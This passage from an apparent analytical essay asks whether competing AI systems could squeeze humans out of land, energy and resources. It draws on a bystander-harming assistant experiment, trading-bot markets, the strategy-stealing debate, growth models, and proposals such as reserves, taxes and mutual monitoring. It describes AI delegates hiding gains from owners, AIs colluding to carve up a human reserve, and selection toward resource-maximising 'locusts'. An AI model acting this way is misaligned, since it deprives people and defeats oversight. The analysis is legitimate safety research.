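Giving the assistant the ability to freeze the bystander for three steps almost guaranteed a loss under one objective but made no such difference under the other. The researchers suggest that an assistant with the first objective treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal, so it stops them. An assistant with the second objective assumes the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to intervene.

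Most of the harm was less direct. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left it there because moving the box would never help the user.

That last case also shows a weakness in the measure, which compares each assistant with one that moves boxes at random. The random assistant will sometimes free the bystander by accident, so an assistant that does nothing for the bystander scores as harmful. Some of the losses in the table may reflect only the absence of these accidental benefits. Whether that matters depends on what the bystander could have expected without any assistant, which the comparison doesn't measure.

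The researchers also rewarded the assistant for both the user's and the bystander's influence in 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Buyers may not choose an assistant that makes this trade.

The assistant in this experiment has no rivals, and the bystander never adapts to it. It is not yet known whether ten assistants with ten different users would interfere with each other or jointly crowd out an eleventh person.

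### How far do these cases resemble power-seeking AIs?

The two markets are the best evidence because real people bear the losses. They support a narrow version of the squeeze claim, that rivals can make third parties worse off without taking anyone's property or intending any harm. Each person's loss is so small that hardly anyone has a reason to fight it. Hardly anyone would have a reason to fight many mildly power-seeking AIs either, if each took a little from a great many people.

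A few competitors dominated these markets despite the large number of bots. A handful of firms won most of the stock-market races, and two operators did most of the searching on Base, using many separate programs that made the market look more crowded than it was. Counting AI agents could similarly overstate the number of competitors, and a few owners could find it easier to collude, as in the price-fixing experiments.

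The bots have much narrower goals than the AIs in the argument. A trading bot operates for profit, so it stops buying gas when the expected profit no longer covers the fee. An AI whose goal was computing power itself would have no such limit. It might keep buying after the boom in speculative tokens ended, so such AIs may absorb more of a new supply than the bots do.

Because people own the trading bots, the markets are less harmful to humans as a group than they look. When a trading firm wins a race, its owners gain what other people lose, minus what the firm spends on speed. If independent AIs won the races and kept the money, humans would lose all of it. Owners also answer to courts and regulators, and they can switch off their bots, which have no means of resisting.

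In both markets, someone other than the racers can change the rules. An exchange could switch to auctions, and a blockchain network could sell places in its blocks. But the problem can continue long after a remedy is proposed. Budish and colleagues proposed their auction in 2013, and Aquilina and colleagues still found a race a minute in work published in 2021. Changing the rules would probably be even harder if the racers were AIs with political influence.

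## Whether humans can compete through AI agents of their own

People who own shares in a trading firm can profit when its computers trade faster than its rivals', even if they react slowly themselves. Humans might likewise compete with AIs for land and energy by owning AIs that compete on their behalf. Such an AI is a delegate if it passes its gains to people. If delegates were good enough, humans would be contenders too, and the squeeze claim's main premise, that humans don't compete, would be false.

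### Copying whatever works

In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then always win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy. Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument.

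In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied a similar idea to humans and AIs. The assumption is that whatever an AI with its own goals could do to influence the long-run future, humans with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips. The two gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally do with them. If humans start with 40% of the world's resources and their AI agents copy whatever strategies work, humans should therefore end up with about 40%.

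People who compete through AI agents wouldn't need to do any of the work themselves. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a guard to protect your children, where the guard supplies the labour in service of your values. He expects human labour to become wildly uncompetitive, but thinks human values might still compete if AIs do the labour.

The assumption protects the share that people start with, so people who own no capital get no protection. It also applies to humans as a group, and some people's delegates may be better than others'. If two people start with equal savings and their delegates earn 9% and 7% a year, the first person will be about two and a half times as rich as the second after 50 years.

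Dai argued in a comment on Christiano's post that the assumption is more like a goal, because people would have to work to make it true. They would need AI agents that do what they want and are as capable as rival AIs. They would also have to avoid being held back by needs and weaknesses that their rivals don't share.

### Can people have delegates that are both obedient and competitive?

Making AI agents that reliably serve people may take extra resources, and the effect on humans' share of resources depends on whether this happens once or repeatedly. Suppose humans and their rivals have 100 units each, and humans spend 20 of theirs on making their agents trustworthy. Humans' share drops from 50% to 44%, and it stays there if both sides then grow at the same rate. If keeping the agents trustworthy makes the human side grow more slowly than its rivals every year, humans' share continues to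 fall.

Christiano and Dai disagree about how much it matters that many people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Christiano thinks this may give AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Dai isn't sure the advantage would come only once, and thinks even a one-time loss could deprive humans of much of what the future might offer. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

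Dai's main objection is that obedience and competitiveness conflict. An AI delegate that respects its owner's wishes may have to act on the owner's mistakes, which rival AIs can exploit. People may also not understand a rival's strategy well enough to tell their delegates to copy it.

Christiano answers that people needn't give detailed instructions. An owner would tell a delegate to make money and keep it under the owner's control, rather than to start a car company. The delegate would use everything rival AIs know about which resources are worth having. Dai suspects that Christiano assumes narrow instructions when he argues that delegates are safe, and broad ones when he argues that they can compete. Christiano replies that the narrow versions are steps in training, and that the finished delegate should do what its owner would want on reflection. Dai and another commenter still found this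 confusing.

Broad instructions seem unavoidable in some markets. An AI agent that waited for its owner's approval would lose every stock-trading race that lasts a few millionths of a second. But an owner who gives broad instructions is less likely to notice when the agent follows them badly or keeps some of the gains.

Even a fully capable AI agent acting for humans might have to give up some opportunities. Carlsmith notes that a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal, while an AI with good values isn't. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or exploitation that humans want to avoid, so they could adopt it only by giving up part of what they were competing for.

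### What rivals can threaten

Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail biological humans as another possible disadvantage. Suppose a rival threatens to poison the air unless a delegate gives up some land. The delegate can't make the same threat in return, because the rival doesn't breathe. The delegate could threaten the rival's computers or power supply, but it needs computers and power too. The human side is therefore vulnerable to both kinds of attack, and the rival to only one.

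More capable delegates wouldn't eliminate this problem, although better defences would reduce it. The problem also makes an even division of resources less reassuring, because a side with half the world's resources may still give in to a threat if the alternative is losing everyone it was supposed to protect.

### The cost of looking after people

Agents that support people also have less to reinvest than rivals that don't. Suppose humans and rival AIs each start with 100 units of resources and earn 10% a year. The rivals reinvest everything, so they grow by 10%. The humans' agents give people 2% of their holdings each year to live on, so they grow by 8%.

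| Year | Human side | Rivals | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 4,690 | 11,739 | 28.5% |
| 100 | 220,000 | 1.4 million | 13.8% |
| 200 | 484 million | 19 billion | 2.5% |

After 50 years the humans' holdings have grown about 47-fold, so people could be much richer despite their smaller share. *Iterate the Game*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies, takes a similar view of the very long run. It predicts that those who grow as fast as possible will make up most of civilisation, and that most of their descendants will live at subsistence level. But it argues that the pockets of people who keep a surplus could be far larger than our entire world.

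Humans' share of resources matters more once the total stops growing. Suppose the total stays at its year-50 level of 16,429 units, but people keep selling a little of what they own to live on, and their share falls as in the table. Over the next 50 years, their holdings drop from 4,690 units to about 2,260. Without new resources to use, rivals can get ahead only by taking what someone else loses, and humans have less than half as much as the rivals to spend on bidding or defence.

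People could slow the fall in their share by saving more. If they spend 2% of their holdings each year, they spend 2 units in the first year but about 87 in the fiftieth. If they spent only 2 units every year, their share would settle at about 44%, the same as if they had lost 20 units at the start, because 20 units earning 10% a year would cover that spending forever. Meeting people's basic needs is therefore a limited burden, as long as those needs stay cheap.

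Necessities may not stay cheap if AIs bid up the price of land and energy. If necessities cost 2 units in the first year and their price rose by 8% a year, the humans' share would fall exactly as in the table, even though people lived no better than before. If the price rose by 10% a year, the human side would have nothing left after 55 years. Delegates might therefore do better to buy land and energy for people early than to chase the highest return.

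Rivals have expenses too. An AI that wants paperclips must eventually use resources to make them, and an AI with mild ambitions may spend much of its income on things other than growth. Suppose AIs with 90 of the rivals' 100 units spend 2% of their holdings a year, as humans do, and one AI with the other 10 reinvests everything. Humans would still have 46.5% of the total after 50 years and 39.6% after 100. That is far better than in the first version, but by then the AI that reinvests everything would have grown from 5% of the total to about 25%. Over a long enough period, whoever spent the least would hold most of the total.

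### Selection against serving humans

Carlsmith calls agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible "locusts", though later in the talk he regrets the label and suggests "power maximizer" instead. They are the extreme case of a rival that has no other use for its resources, and he considers them the hardest version of the problem.

He distinguishes this problem from an ordinary wasteful race, in which two AIs might burn resources to reach distant galaxies first, although both would rather go slower and have more left to use. Those two could both gain from an agreement to slow down. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it has no reason to agree to stop, because it wants to burn resources. Humans could match its speed only by burning the galaxies they wanted to use.

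How much this matters depends partly on whether attackers have the advantage in space. A commenter replying to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum guesses that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thinks serious precautions would be necessary if defenders didn't have enough of an advantage. The estimate covers the future's overall value and doesn't measure how much humans would keep.

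AIs could become more like locusts even if nobody built them that way. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AIs. Natural selection requires only that AIs differ from one another, that new ones resemble those they came from, and that some spread faster than others. An AI that uses fewer resources on humans has more left to copy itself.

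Selection might be slow, though. Suppose delegates holding 1% of all delegated wealth stop paying people and grow their holdings at 10% a year, while the rest grow theirs at 8%. The non-payers would take about 250 years to hold half of the delegated wealth. If investments returned 100% a year and the other delegates still paid out a fifth of their earnings, it would take about 44 years. Selection is therefore a much more urgent problem if AIs make the economy grow very quickly.

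These figures also leave out how owners would respond. Owners wouldn't knowingly keep a delegate that had stopped paying them. As long as people choose which AIs to copy, selection favours AIs that appear to serve their owners well. This helps humans if owners can see what their delegates are doing. It helps less if delegates can hide some of their gains, or if AIs with property rights can pay for their own computing and don't need owners.

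Millidge worries that AIs could also drift from human interests without competitive pressure. Even AIs that start out well aligned will keep learning from one another and reconsidering their views. If their values change at random, almost any change will take them further from what humans want. People could replace a delegate with an earlier copy, but they would lose what it had learned since. Carlsmith points out that rivals who don't mind if their values change don't have to spend resources preventing it.

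Carlsmith doesn't think a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. They might also develop a great variety of strategies, as organisms in an ecosystem do. But even if the locusts' own lives had value, that would give them no reason to leave anything for humans.

### Land and energy that AIs can't take

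If delegates can't keep up with rivals, humans could try to limit the competition. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, at least against locusts, but he finds the idea frightening. An authority that can stop any dangerous competitor from growing might become totalitarian or prevent all change. It would also need to foresee new threats, including those from within its own ranks.

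A narrower rule could reserve enough land, energy, clean air and water for people to live on. Humans might then be safe even if they owned only 1% of the world's wealth, because the rule would protect the amount of resources they need rather than a share of the total. They wouldn't need to match their rivals' growth, and AIs could compete for everything outside the reserve.

Such a rule would have to settle whether people can sell their part. If they can, a family might sell in a bad year and lose its protection permanently. But a ban on sales would stop people from accepting a fortune from an AI for land they don't need. Short leases might be a reasonable compromise, since people would earn rent and get the land back.

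Courts and police could enforce the reserve at first. Once AIs held most of the power, it would depend on human delegates guarding it and on other AIs respecting it. A clear boundary would help, because everyone could see when an AI crossed it, but the AIs could still agree to divide the reserve among themselves.

### Taxing the contenders

A tax on contested resources could protect the humans' share as well as their living standards. In the growth example, suppose everyone pays 1% of their holdings each year, and the human side receives and reinvests all the revenue. Both sides then grow by 9% a year, instead of 10% for the rivals and 8% for the human side, so each keeps half. With a tax of 0.5%, the humans' share would fall slowly towards 25% but never below it.

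Unlike a reserve, a tax works only if someone can measure what every AI owns and collect part of it each year. AIs that paid the 1% tax might help catch one that evaded it, because after 50 years the evader would be about 58% larger than an AI that started at the same size and paid.

But the AIs would lose that reason to pay if they all stopped together. Humans and their delegates would then need the power to make the AIs pay, or would have to offer something in return that the AIs couldn't get for less. Starting the tax early helps the human side keep the resources it needs to go on collecting.

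### An inheritance from space

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose giving people new capital before their skills become worthless. They take up Eric Drexler's idea of an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space. People could trade their shares, but Peterson and colleagues suggest holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because hardly anyone has experience managing such wealth.

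They expect this to meet less opposition than redistributing existing property, since nobody has to give anything up. It could also prevent a wasteful race to claim the resources. But a one-time gift doesn't remove a difference in growth rates. In the example, doubling the humans' initial holdings would keep them ahead of their rivals for only about 38 years. Each further doubling would add another 38 years, so a large enough inheritance could protect humans for centuries, provided AIs respected human claims to places the AIs had reached first.

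Peterson and colleagues would enforce such claims through a network of automated systems that monitor one another as well as everyone else. If one system malfunctioned, the others would act against it, so people wouldn't have to trust any single institution. The network would have an effective monopoly on force. It could therefore protect humans even when AIs owned most of the world's wealth, but only if most of the systems kept following the original rules.

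Starting the network may be harder still. Peterson and colleagues want everyone to deploy it at the same time, but whoever is ready first could attack instead, and fear of this gives others a reason to strike even earlier. They see no simple answer. The watchers would also need very secure computers, and Peterson and colleagues think software security measures that cost even 3% more than insecure alternatives are very unlikely to become widespread. Competition could therefore keep this protective network from being built.

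### Institutions for many AIs

*Welcome New Players*, another chapter from the Foresight Institute, proposes relying on checks and balances. It takes the US Constitution as a model because the Constitution gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against one another. Many AIs with different goals would similarly restrain each other. The chapter argues that people needn't worry about what these AIs want if the AIs can get it only through voluntary cooperation.

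That would rule out theft, but rivals in the growth example get ahead simply by reinvesting more. The inheritance Peterson and colleagues describe would partly address this problem by giving people more to invest.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post describing the Foresight Institute's funding plans, suggests that personal AIs could act as fiduciaries for their owners. They could find deals, negotiate terms and back their promises by letting others inspect their code. Millions of people with small holdings might then be able to act together, for example by refusing to sell land below a certain price. However, rival AIs could use the same methods, and the chapter on new players warns that they might become better than humans at making binding commitments.

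The AIs themselves would be the main enforcers of these institutions. Each would be a small part of a large economy and would benefit from rules that let it trade with all the others. The chapter acknowledges that this could break down if one AI became nearly as large as the rest of the world. *Iterate the Game* adds that the rules must offer future AIs more than they could expect to gain by overthrowing those rules.

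As with property rights, the AIs might settle on rules that leave humans out. They would probably lose more by doing so if humans and their delegates still controlled a large share of resources. In the growth example, humans and their delegates have 28.5% of the world's resources after 50 years, enough to be valuable trading partners or dangerous opponents. After 200 years they have 2.5%, and the other AIs could probably do without them.
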